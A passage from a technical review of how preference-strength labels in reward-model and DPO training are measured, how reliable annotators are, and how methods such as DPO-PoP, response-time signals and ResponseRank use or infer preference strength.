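A statistic that isolates strength would keep only the cases in which two annotators prefer the same response, then compute kappa on the strengths alone. In the example above it would be zero. Wang and colleagues do not report it, but their final figure limits what it can be. In the filtered data, the remaining annotators of each pair always agree on direction, because the only mixed answers within the two-grade limit are −1 and 1, and their averages round to zero. Everything that separates 0.878 from 1 is therefore disagreement about strength. Since the two responses win about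 equally often,

strength kappa ≈ 1 − (1 − 0.878) · (average squared strength) / (variance of strength).

If annotators use the three grades equally often, the last fraction is 7 and the strength kappa is 0.15. The fraction is at least 4 for any mix of the three grades, so the strength kappa is at most about 0.51. Both kappa values are for the three closest ratings, and two annotators picked at random would probably agree less.

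*I play of the cello* (2026), a study of sentence naturalness, comes closest to measuring agreement on strength directly. It reports agreement on whether a preference is strong separately from agreement on its direction. In one set of 50 Japanese sentence pairs, annotators always preferred the native phrasing, so direction could not contribute to agreement and its kappa was necessarily zero. Kappa for strong against weaker preferences was substantial, so people can evidently agree about strength when the question is narrow. But judging which phrase sounds more natural to a native speaker is a much narrower task than judging which chatbot answer is better, and the first annotator had also chosen the content of the sentences.

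Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students compare 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's data, with two students per pair. Kappa was 0.43 for signed strength on a five-point scale and 0.40 for direction alone. The two figures are close because signed kappa mostly measures direction. They also conclude that language models agree moderately with people about which response is better but only poorly about how much better. They derived most of the model labels from how predictable each response was to the model, and the largest model had eight billion parameters, so this result is a weak guide to today's much stronger models.

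Raw data also contain many contradictory strong preferences. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined individual ratings from HelpSteer2 and from MultiPref, a dataset with four annotators per pair. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one annotator significantly preferred A while another significantly preferred B. (For HelpSteer2, the researchers inferred preferences from separate helpfulness scores and counted a difference of two points or more as significant.) In samples of disagreements from the two datasets, they attributed 38% and 44% partly to length, but only 14% and 24% to errors in a response. A split like the one in the ten votes is therefore more likely to reflect taste than a mistake that only four people noticed.

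### The held-out-annotator audit

If strong labels are informative, they should predict which response another annotator will prefer. Khorasani and colleagues tested this on HelpSteer3. They set aside one annotator's rating of a pair, kept the case only if the others all preferred the same response, and checked whether the held-out annotator preferred it too.

| Average strength among the other annotators | Held-out ratings | Agreement on direction |
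|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Above 1.5 and below 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

The top and bottom rows differ by 3.65 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 2.98 to 4.32. Khorasani and colleagues conclude that stronger labels predict more reproducible preference directions. They caution that the 100% rates hold only where the other annotators were unanimous, so those rates do not mean universal agreement.

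A more basic problem is that the filter guarantees the 100% in the lower two rows. According to NVIDIA, the released data contain at most three ratings per pair, all of which passed the two-grade limit. If two annotators answer 2, a third who preferred the other response would answer −1 or lower, at least three grades away, and the filter would exclude the pair. Annotators in the released data can disagree about which response is better only if all of them chose the mildest grade.

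The published counts fit this explanation exactly. The 96.35% corresponds to 118 dissenting ratings. If each comes from a different pair, with ratings such as 1, 1 and −1, each of those pairs contributes one case to the audit and each unanimous pair contributes three. The 2,467 pairs then yield 118 + 3 · 2,349 = 7,165 cases, the number reported. Random ratings filtered in the same way would give 90%, 100% and 100%, so the audit can't show that strong labels predict agreement. A fair audit would need unfiltered ratings, such as MultiPref's.

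HelpSteer2 contains some evidence that mild preferences are unreliable. A label is zero when the three retained annotators all chose the mildest grade but disagreed about direction, and this is true of 22% of labels. At most another 33% come from three annotators who all chose the mildest grade and agreed about direction. So when all three saw only a slight difference, they disagreed about its direction at least 40% of the time, compared with 75% if they had chosen directions at random. The filter makes it impossible to calculate the corresponding figure for stronger grades.

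### Asking the same person again

Differences in taste can explain disagreement between people more easily than they can explain a person changing their own answer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten participants to repeat a total of 75 comparisons between responses to their own queries, three days later and without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response again in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first said "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had said "slightly better". The researchers then tested their models only on the strong preferences.

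The difference of 15 points has a standard error of about 11, so the evidence is suggestive at best. Participants could also answer "about the same", so failing to repeat a choice does not always mean reversing it. The repeat rates can be roughly converted into loss weights by assuming that a person picks their true favourite with a fixed probability on each occasion and that ties never occur. Under these assumptions, the probabilities are 85% for strong preferences and 71% for slight ones. In log-odds, a strong vote is then worth about 1.9 slight ones. This is less than the 3 that HelpSteer2's weights assume, but still enough for B to win the ten votes. The study reports whether participants chose the same side again, not whether they chose the same strength.

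Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for the same problem in existing data. They argue that some ratings are "non-attitudes", answers from people who have no opinion but respond because someone asked. They also argue that people construct other preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. The first idea comes from survey research and the second from research on judgment and decision-making. To find examples, they searched two datasets for annotators who had rated the same or very similar content more than once.

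In PRISM, where people score chatbot responses on a slider from 1 to 100, the researchers found 44 exact repeats with scores at least 15 points apart. One annotator gave the same greeting in reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These proportions do not show how common non-attitudes are, since the cases were selected for being inconsistent. It is also unclear how common inconsistent scores are overall. The researchers report that only 20% of 683 near-duplicate pairs differed by 15 points or more, yet the average difference was 23.7. For both to be true, the inconsistent pairs would have to differ by at least 58 points on average, while the 44 exact repeats differ by 35.

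In PluriHarms, the second dataset of Ghafouri and colleagues, people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. When the researchers judged two prompts equivalent in meaning, the same annotator's ratings of them differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, because inconsistent annotators gave lower harm ratings on average. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as evidence that inconsistency is biased toward permissiveness. A ceiling effect could explain part of this pattern, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

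These are scores for single responses or prompts, not strength labels. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that comparisons between clearly better and worse responses probably rest on stable preferences. Their findings matter more for close pairs. HelpSteer2's annotators could not report a tie, so someone with no real preference had to pick one response and would most likely rate it "slightly better".

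### How many raters a score needs

The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how much of the variation in ratings comes from the responses and how much from the people rating them. For a single rater it is

ICC = V(responses) / [V(responses) + V(raters) + V(residual)],

where V(raters) is the variance due to some people giving higher scores than others, and V(residual) is everything left over. For the average of k raters, the last two variances are divided by k.

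Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, used the ICC to compare how reliably people rate written responses and the same responses read aloud. They collected ratings from 94 people for two responses to each of 100 prompts from PRISM conversations, on a scale of 1 to 100. A single rater had an ICC of 0.24 for text and 0.31 for audio, while the average of about nine raters reached 0.74 and 0.81. An ICC of 0.5 is usually considered moderate and 0.75 good, so one rater's reliability is poor, the average of three or four is moderate, and the average of nine is good for audio and nearly good for text. For three raters, the number HelpSteer2 averages, the formula gives 0.49 for text.

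The intraclass correlation (ICC) of a score is only an approximate guide to the reliability of a strength label. When one person compares two responses, any tendency to score generously raises both scores and cancels out, which makes the comparison more reliable than either score. But two responses to the same prompt may differ less than responses chosen at random, which leaves less real variation to detect.

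### What one person means by "much better"

A person can rate consistently and still use the scale differently from everyone else. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which three annotators scored the output of eight systems and gave average scores of 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. The correlations between annotators were about 0.17. Differences in average score don't affect correlation, but measures that count them as disagreement gave 0.116 (the ICC for one rater) and 0.014 (Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa). The researchers had first reported the correlations as evidence of agreement.

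Comparisons avoid much of this problem. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same experts both score and compare 150 Chinese paintings. Agreement between the experts' rankings was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. They explain that an average score mixes a painting's quality with how each expert uses the scale. However, these were plain comparisons with an option for ties, and adding a strength label brings back part of the scale problem.

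Suppose annotator i's signed answer is roughly aᵢ + bᵢ · d, where d is the reward gap. The constant aᵢ is the annotator's habit of favouring the first or second response, and showing the responses in random order cancels it on average. Random order does not cancel the factor bᵢ, which measures how readily the annotator uses strong grades. If one annotator always ticks "slightly better", another always ticks "much better", and they always agree on which response is better, their answers have a correlation of 1 but a kappa of 0.60, lower than the 0.857 for annotators who choose strengths at random.

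Real datasets show signs of such differences. In three of HelpSteer3's four subsets, labels cluster around "better" in each direction, but in the multilingual subset, whose annotators came from a separate vendor, they cluster around zero. *HelpSteer3-Preference* suggests that the vendor for the other three subsets may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgments, or that the multilingual prompts, which came from an older source, were easier. Neither explanation is enough alone, because the vendor for those three subsets also supplied HelpSteer2's annotators, whose labels cluster around zero, and the prompts for one of the three, the coding subset, came from the same source as the multilingual ones.

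Kappa also depends on how spread out the labels are, because it divides disagreement by that spread. The multilingual subset has the lowest kappa, 0.857 against 0.896 for general prompts, but its labels are less spread out. Using the spread of the final labels as an approximation, the average squared disagreement was about 0.83 for multilingual pairs and 0.87 for general ones, so the multilingual annotators may not have disagreed more.

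Even whether people read or hear a response can shift their category thresholds. When Broukhim and colleagues' participants chose a winner, their scores for the two responses differed by a median of 34 points for text but only 20 for audio.

A question must work the same way for everyone who answers it, a requirement psychologists call measurement invariance. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. They point out that asking people the same question twice can't detect this, because each will apply their own interpretation consistently. Repeating a question also won't reveal that someone always uses "much better" for small differences. Detecting that requires many people's answers to the same pairs, or many answers from each person.

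Developers who know which annotator gave each label can estimate separate thresholds for each person or, like Kaufmann and colleagues, compare strengths only within one annotator's answers. HelpSteer3's published data does not allow either approach, because it includes a score and a short reason for each rating but no annotator identifier.

### What a misplaced strength label does to each loss

Suppose the four raters who preferred B in the ten-vote example thought it only slightly better, but they use the top grade for almost any preference. The table compares the best-fitting gap for the labels they should have given with the gap for the labels they gave. The settings are the same as before, including margins and weights of 1 and 3 and soft labels of 0.75 and 0.95. The squared loss uses target gaps of 1 and 3. The last column shows how many of the four labels must be wrongly set to the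 top grade before the model favours B.

| Loss | Gap, labels as meant | Gap, labels as given | Misplaced labels that put B ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 0.41 | 0.41 | Never |
| Cumulative model | 0.10 | −0.72 | 1 |
| Adjacent-categories model | 0.03 | −0.25 | 1 |
| Margin | 0.73 | 0.40 | Never |
| Weight | 0.41 | −0.69 | 2 |
| Soft label | 0.20 | −0.12 | 3 |
| Squared loss | 0.20 | −0.60 | 2 |

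Losses that let a minority with strong preferences win when its labels are accurate also let it win when its labels are exaggerated. The two ordinal models have the best statistical justification, but they are the most vulnerable here because one misplaced label is enough to change the outcome. In the cumulative model, promoting one vote for B from "slightly better" to "much better" changes the total pull at d = 0 by 0.65, while reversing the direction of a slight vote changes it by only 0.46. The margin keeps A ahead either way, so it is also insensitive to correct strength labels.

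When each pair has only one label, the direction of an error matters. If an annotator marks a slight preference as "much better", a weight triples the pair's pull at every gap. A margin barely changes the pull at the start but makes it about four times as strong at a gap of 3. In DPO with β = 0.1, the larger margin raises the required change in relative probability from a factor of about 22,000 to about 10^13. A soft label raises the target gap from 1.10 to 2.94, which limits the damage. The cumulative model loses its upper threshold, so a gap that should settle at 0.5 keeps growing.

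The opposite error, understating a preference, does the most harm to losses that set an upper limit on the gap. Suppose a cautious annotator marks a large difference as "slightly better" and the model already has the correct gap of 3. The cumulative model then pushes the gap down with a force of 0.83, the squared loss with a force of 2 and the soft label with a force of 0.20. A loss with a margin or a weight would still push the gap gently upward. Bold annotators are therefore a greater danger when ratings are used as weights, and cautious ones when they are used as targets or in ordinal models.

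An exaggerated label also raises a learned noise scale, so the final model learns less from that prompt at the start of training.

Random errors do less damage than raters' habits because they average out across pairs. Suppose the strength ratings were pure noise and only the direction of each preference was informative. Soft labels of 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95 would act on average like a constant label of 0.85, and margins of 1, 2 and 3 would act much like one constant margin. Random weights of 1, 2 and 3 would not change the average gradient's direction but would make the gradient noisier, so 7,000 pairs would provide about as much information as 6,000 equally weighted ones. This may partly explain why Afsharrad and colleagues could move every label by one grade without lowering benchmark accuracy.

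Annotators' rating habits do not average out when different annotators rate different kinds of prompts. Weights based on HelpSteer3's grades would give a general pair roughly a fifth more influence than a multilingual one on average, whether the responses differed more or the multilingual annotators were more reserved. Dividing each subset's strengths by their average would remove that difference, but also any real difference in how much the choice of response mattered.

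Constant margins and constant soft labels can improve on plain Bradley-Terry, so a method can beat the plain loss even if its strength labels contain no information. A developer can check for this with one extra training run, after shuffling the strength labels among pairs without changing which response is preferred. If the shuffled run does equally well, the gain did not come from what annotators said about the strength of each preference. Shuffling only within each annotator's own pairs would also separate the labels' information about the pair from their information about the annotator.

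## Inferring strength without asking for a rating

Annotators use rating scales differently, so some researchers ask an easier question instead, or estimate strength from how long annotators took to decide, how many of them agreed, or how another model scores the pair. Each method relies on its own assumption, which is often harder to check than a rating.

### Asking which preference is stronger

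Someone who can't say how much better A is than B may still know whether that difference is bigger than the one between C and D. Chittepu and colleagues call this judgment a preference over preferences. The two pairs can come from different prompts, so the judgment provides the comparison across prompts that plain choices lack in Whitfill and Slocum's theorem. It can also distinguish two differences that would both get the top grade on a rating scale. The idea comes from MACBETH, a 1994 decision-analysis method that builds a numerical value scale from qualitative judgments about differences in attractiveness. Such judgments are enough in theory. Kaufmann and colleagues recount Suppes and Winet's proof that a complete ordering of differences fixes everything about a utility scale except its zero and unit, provided the options are rich enough.

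The training objective, DPO-PoP, uses the weaker preference as a margin for the stronger one:

−log σ(d_strong − m), where m is d_weak, clipped to lie between 0 and 10.

Both gaps are implicit reward gaps. The program treats m as a constant when it computes the gradient (stop-gradient), because otherwise the model could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. Without clipping, the margins grew without limit and the loss could explode. The program also computes m from a slowly updated average of the model's parameters, which keeps the margin from jumping between steps.

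At the start of training every gap is zero, so the margin is zero and the loss equals ordinary DPO's. The margins then grow with the gaps. Most pairs are the stronger one in some comparisons and the weaker one in others, so as one pair's gap grows, it raises the gap required of the next, which probably explains the explosions. The limit of 10 is still loose, because at β = 0.1 it corresponds to a factor of e^100 in relative probability.

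The DPO-PoP loss is not a likelihood for the labeller's answer. If the labeller picked the stronger preference with probability σ(d_strong − d_weak), the answer would also be evidence that the weaker gap, d_weak, is small, and training would push that gap down. DPO-PoP discards this evidence by stopping the gradient through d_weak.

Chittepu and colleagues build their comparisons in two ways. Iterative sampling pairs each preference with k weaker ones, so all preferences get about the same amount of training. Random sampling draws two preferences and compares their strength. Only the stronger one receives a gradient, so this method also gives stronger preferences more weight. With twice as many comparisons as preferences (k = 2), the strongest preference in the dataset receives about four updates, the median one two and the weakest none.

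### What DPO-PoP gains

In the main experiments, the researchers trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback with six random seeds. Instead of asking people to compare preferences, they computed the answers from differences in the dataset's scores, which come from language models. They also used these differences directly as "true" margins and weights. Win rates are against plain DPO and were measured with the reward model UltraRM.

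| Method | Held-out pairs ranked correctly | RewardBench | Win rate | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | 75.5% | – | 11.7% |
| Margin of 1 | 71.2% | 75.8% | 54.9% | 11.7% |
| True margin | 71.9% | 77.5% | 61.3% | 12.4% |
| True weight | 72.1% | 77.1% | 53.7% | 11.0% |
| DPO-PoP, iterative | 80.0% | 76.7% | 57.8% | 12.3% |
| DPO-PoP, random | 71.1% | 78.9% | 62.4% | 14.2% |

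The second and third rows compare a fixed margin with one that follows strength, which most margin studies don't do. The true margins won by more than six points, which is fairly good evidence that the strength information helped. The evidence would be stronger if the two kinds of margin had been the same size on average. Random DPO-PoP beat the true margins by only 1.1 points, less than the uncertainty, but its lead on AlpacaEval 2 was larger.

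Iterative sampling ranked far more held-out pairs correctly but produced worse text than random sampling. Chittepu and colleagues found that it gets more of the weak pairs right at the expense of strong ones, and suspect that it overfits noisy weak preferences. They support this with a bound on the error of a linear reward model, which contains the term

(2ΛR/n) · √(1/m₁² + … + 1/mₙ²),

where n is the number of pairs, Λ limits the length of the parameter vector and R that of the feature differences. Iterative sampling produces more small margins and therefore a larger bound. But a single margin of zero makes the bound infinite, and DPO-PoP starts with all margins at zero, so this is an intuition at best.

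The noise tests cast doubt on where the gains come from. When the researchers reversed the comparisons at random with probabilities up to 50%, the accuracy of iterative DPO-PoP rose slightly. At 50% the comparisons contain no information about strength, so something else must explain the jump from 71% to 80%. In another test, the researchers made reversals more likely when the two preferences were similar in strength. At the highest noise level, two preferences whose score differences were two points apart had a 47% chance of being in the wrong order, yet random DPO-PoP still won 59% of the time, compared with 56% at the lowest level. Chittepu and colleagues call this robustness. It may equally mean that much of the benefit doesn't depend on the labels, although win rates did fall when comparisons were reversed regardless of strength.

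The amount of training matters too. With k = 2, DPO-PoP trains on twice as many examples as the baselines. On the full dataset, no baseline reached 62.4% even with a second epoch, but the researchers did not repeat this check on smaller datasets, where DPO-PoP looked best. With 7,500 preferences, random DPO-PoP won 77% of comparisons at k = 4 and true margins won 60%. At k = 1, where both methods train on the same number of examples, DPO-PoP won 57%.

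The same caution applies to the most realistic test, because DPO-PoP again had up to twice as many training examples. In this test, GPT-4.1-mini compared preferences drawn from a set of 5,000. DPO-PoP won 62.2% of comparisons against plain DPO, while true margins won 56.9% and weights won 50.7%. RewardBench scores were nearly equal, and weights ranked more held-out pairs correctly than any other method.

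It is still unclear whether people can answer the question reliably. Comparing two preferences means reading two prompts and four responses, and at k = 2 a developer needs two such comparisons for every pair. By contrast, adding a price took Whitfill and Slocum's labelers little extra time. The question also makes sense only to a labeler who agrees with both preferences. In the ten-vote example, B's four supporters could not sensibly say how strong the preference for A is.

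### Why a fast choice might be a strong one

Response times cost nothing to collect. Psychologists explain their link to preference with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches one of two barriers. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a simple version. Let μ be the reward gap, which sets the average speed at which evidence builds up, and place the barriers at +1 and −1. Then

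P(A chosen) = σ(2μ), and average decision time = tanh(μ)/μ.

The choice follows the Bradley-Terry model with d = 2μ. Code a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and the average choice is tanh(μ), so

μ = average choice / average decision time.

Decision times are most useful when choices are nearly unanimous. Raising μ from 3 to 6 halves the decision time. It also moves the share choosing A from 99.8% to almost exactly 100%, but no realistic dataset could detect that difference. According to the variance formulas of Sawarni and colleagues, when μ is 3, estimating it from choices alone takes about 34 times as many judgments as estimating it from both choices and times. The ratio is only about 1.2 when μ is 0.5 and 73% choose A.

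With one judgment per pair, there are no averages to divide. Let Y be the choice, T the time and t(x) an estimate of the average time for pair x. The obvious loss, (Y − μ · t(x))², passes any error in t(x) straight on to the reward. Sawarni and colleagues therefore train in two stages. They first fit a rough gap μ₀ from plain choices and an estimate of t(x), and then minimize

[Y − (T − t(x)) · μ₀ − μ · t(x)]².

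The added term makes the loss orthogonal, meaning that small errors in μ₀ and t(x) affect the final estimate only through their squares and products. The method beat choice-only training in the paper's experiments, which included a task with images.

The speed of a choice mostly measures how easy two options are to tell apart. In principle, it could also distinguish a strong preference from a low-noise one, because if the barriers stay at the same height, average choice divided by average time gives the gap whatever the noise. But in the earlier example, a medical error that is hard to spot creates a large gap and an obvious typo creates a small one. The method would recover both gaps only if people took about twelve times as long to choose on the typo. In reality they would spot the typo at once, and the method would give a large gap for it.

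Evidence from economics and psychology, which Kaufmann and colleagues review, supports a link between faster choices and stronger preferences. People choose faster between foods when they like one much more, and they take longest over risky choices when they are close to indifferent. Observers can infer other people's preferences from how quickly they choose. But fatigue, boredom, payment and personal caution also affect speed, choosing between two attractive but conflicting options can take a long time, and people who are bargaining may change their pace to mislead the other side. For text, the largest confound is probably reading time. If reading takes a minute and the decision takes two seconds, a 5% error in the estimated reading time is three seconds, which is longer than the decision itself.

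### Ranking pairs within comparable groups

ResponseRank, the method of Kaufmann and colleagues, assumes much less. It sorts pairs into groups within which the signal should be comparable, such as pairs judged by the same annotator, and uses only their order. Within a group, a faster choice counts as a stronger one. Number the k pairs from strongest to weakest, with gaps d₁ to d_k. The loss is the sum over j of

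−log[e^(d_j) / (e^(d_j) + … + e^(d_k) + 1)].

This is the Plackett-Luce model, which builds a ranking by repeatedly choosing the next item from those that remain. The 1 stands for an artificial last item with a gap of zero, and ranking every pair above it makes the model favour the response the annotator chose. A group with one pair gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, so pairs without a strength signal can stay in the training set.

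Unlike DPO-PoP, this loss can push weaker gaps down. If all gaps are zero, two pairs in one group start with pulls of 0.67 and 0.17, while Bradley-Terry gives 0.5 to each. In a group of three the pulls are 0.75, 0.42 and −0.08, so training at first moves the weakest pair slightly toward the rejected response. In a group of five the weakest pair's pull is −0.45, so if a large group is ordered wrongly, training can push a pair with a strong preference toward its rejected response.

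To measure whether a model has learned preference strength, Kaufmann and colleagues propose the Pearson distance correlation. It is the correlation, over random pairs of items, between the absolute true gap in utility and the absolute predicted gap. It is 1 if the predicted gaps are proportional to the true ones and 0 if they are unrelated. Because the metric ignores direction, a model that reversed every preference could still score 1, so it is meaningful only alongside accuracy. It also requires true utilities, which exist only in simulations.

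In the simulations, small networks learned from 50 comparisons divided among five groups that worked at different speeds. The table shows the distance correlation, averaged over 100 runs, for three ways of generating choices and times.

| Method | Noise-free | Noisy choices and times | Drift-diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| ResponseRank | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
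| ResponseRank without groups | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| ResponseRank, times shuffled | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

ResponseRank also ranked more pairs correctly, and it matched Bradley-Terry's full-data results with 61–83% of the comparisons. The shuffled row, a control missing from most work on strength labels, shows that the gain here comes from the response times. But the model does worse than one that ignores time if the times are uninformative or are pooled across people of different speeds. Even Bradley-Terry reaches about 0.5, so a model can learn a good deal about strength from choices alone.

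Real response times failed as a signal of preference strength in experiments by Kaufmann and colleagues. They trained eight-billion-parameter reward models on MultiPref, with 30 seeds per method, and tested them on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench.

| Source of the ranking | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley-Terry) | 52.6% |
| Random order | 47.7% |
| Response time | 47.2% |
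| Stated strength, slight or clear | 53.2% |
| Agreement among four annotators | 55.6% |

Response times did no better than a random order. The recorded times included writing justifications and answering other questions, so they were a poor measure of the decision itself. Within one annotator's work, time had a correlation of 0.47 with text length and only −0.08 with agreement. Also grouping pairs by length weakened the correlation with agreement to −0.05, because much of the slight link between time and strength came from length. Simpler tasks with a single forced choice may give better data, but no result for chatbot responses shows this yet.

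Kaufmann and colleagues also tested whether better reward models lead to better behaviour, using three simulated robots and a highway-merging task. They used the true difference in return as the strength signal. Without added noise, ResponseRank's final reward was higher in three of the four tasks, but with five runs each, most differences were within the margin of error. In the swimming task, for example, it scored 168 against 21, with a margin of error of 202.

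### Agreement among annotators

Annotator agreement was the only signal that clearly improved ResponseRank on real data, but it still relies on ratings. The score averages four annotators' answers, counting a clear preference as 1 and a slight one as 0.5, with opposite signs for opposite choices. With this signal, ResponseRank also needed almost three times as many judgments to match Bradley-Terry, because it used about 30% fewer pairs but four annotations per pair instead of one.

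Giving the same information to Bradley-Terry as soft labels changed its RewardBench 2 score by at most half a point in either direction, which was not statistically significant. So the three-point gain depended on the ranking loss as well as on the extra annotators. Larger groups helped when the scores were clean. Shuffling half of the scores made ResponseRank perform worse than Bradley-Terry, though it affected groups of two much less.

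Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, use agreement as a margin. If k of n judges choose A, the margin is

m = |k − n/2| / (n/2),

which is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. The ten votes give 0.2. With that margin on every vote, the best-fitting gap is 0.45 in favour of A, compared with 0.41 without it, because the formula counts heads and ignores how strongly anyone feels.

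A margin is an odd way to use a vote count. With one label per pair, an evenly split pair has a margin of zero, but the loss still widens its gap without limit. At the start of training, the gradient on the gap has a magnitude of 0.55 for a 6–4 pair and 0.73 for a unanimous one. Training on the votes themselves would give average gradients of 0.1 and 0.5, and would stop widening the 6–4 gap at 0.41. Because the margin uses an absolute value, it is still 1 when all ten judges contradict the original annotator, so the loss pushes hardest for a label that none of them support.

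The ten judges were samples from one language model, Llama 3 70B. The researchers trained a small reward model with these margins and compared its predictions on 150 pairs with three people's estimates of how many out of ten would prefer each response. On the four datasets it had trained on, the correlation was 0.75, compared with 0.73 for the baseline, an existing public model. On two other datasets it was 0.49, compared with 0.38, but those contributed only 50 pairs, too few to be sure of a difference that size. The researchers did not train a second model in the same way without the margins.

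Agreement can also guide which pairs to train on. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, built four sets of 2,000 summary comparisons from OpenAI's data. The set with the lowest agreement gave the least accurate reward model, but a set with a range of agreement levels beat the set with the highest. Scores from the high-agreement model correlated more with factual consistency (0.75) than with coherence (0.35), while scores from the mixed-set model correlated more with coherence (0.54) than with factual consistency (0.35). Training on near-unanimous pairs may thus improve some kinds of quality more than others, and a loss that favours those pairs would have the same bias.

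### Strength estimated by a model

The easiest source of preference strength is another model's scores. UltraFeedback already contains them, and a reward model can score any other dataset. Chittepu and colleagues describe several variants. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* sets the margin for each pair to the average score gap over an ensemble of reward models. Another method uses a reward model's score gap as a weight. A third uses the average gap in a training batch as the margin, which does not measure the strength of the preference in any particular pair.

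If the reward model learned from the same plain choices, its gaps add no new evidence about how strongly annotators felt, but using them as margins still inflates the implied agreement. For the earlier 70–30 split, using the Bradley-Terry gap of 0.85 as the margin in a second round of training raises the best-fitting gap to 1.32. Repeating this gives 1.69 and then 2.02, and later rounds add about 0.29 each. The implied share preferring A rises from 70% to 79%, 84% and 88% without any new votes. Weighting all the votes by the gap, or replacing them with the model's own probabilities, would leave the best-fitting gap at 0.85.

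An ensemble reduces the errors that differ between its members but not the errors they share, and members trained on the same data are likely to share some. Sampling one judge ten times has the same weakness. If Llama 3 favours longer answers, all ten judgments will tend to favour the longer answer, and the formula will imply that the population is unanimous.

A judge model's estimate of strength adds information when the model can assess the answers better than the annotators can. For example, a stronger model may identify a medical answer as dangerous when both answers look plausible to a crowdworker. Training on its estimates is then a form of distillation, and the strength reflects the judge's standards. If the judge and the annotator disagree about which answer is better, the developer also has to decide which judgment to trust, since a large gap in the judge's scores is then a reason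 to doubt the annotator's label rather than give it more weight.

The evaluation can also be circular. UltraRM, which judged the DPO-PoP models, was trained on UltraFeedback, the dataset that also supplied the true margins and the answers about which preference was stronger. It agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on only 69% of the 512 prompts that Chittepu and colleagues checked. With UltraRM as the judge, the models trained on pairs weighted by strength had a 53.7% win rate against plain DPO, but on AlpacaEval 2 they scored slightly lower than plain DPO, at 11.0% against 11.7%.
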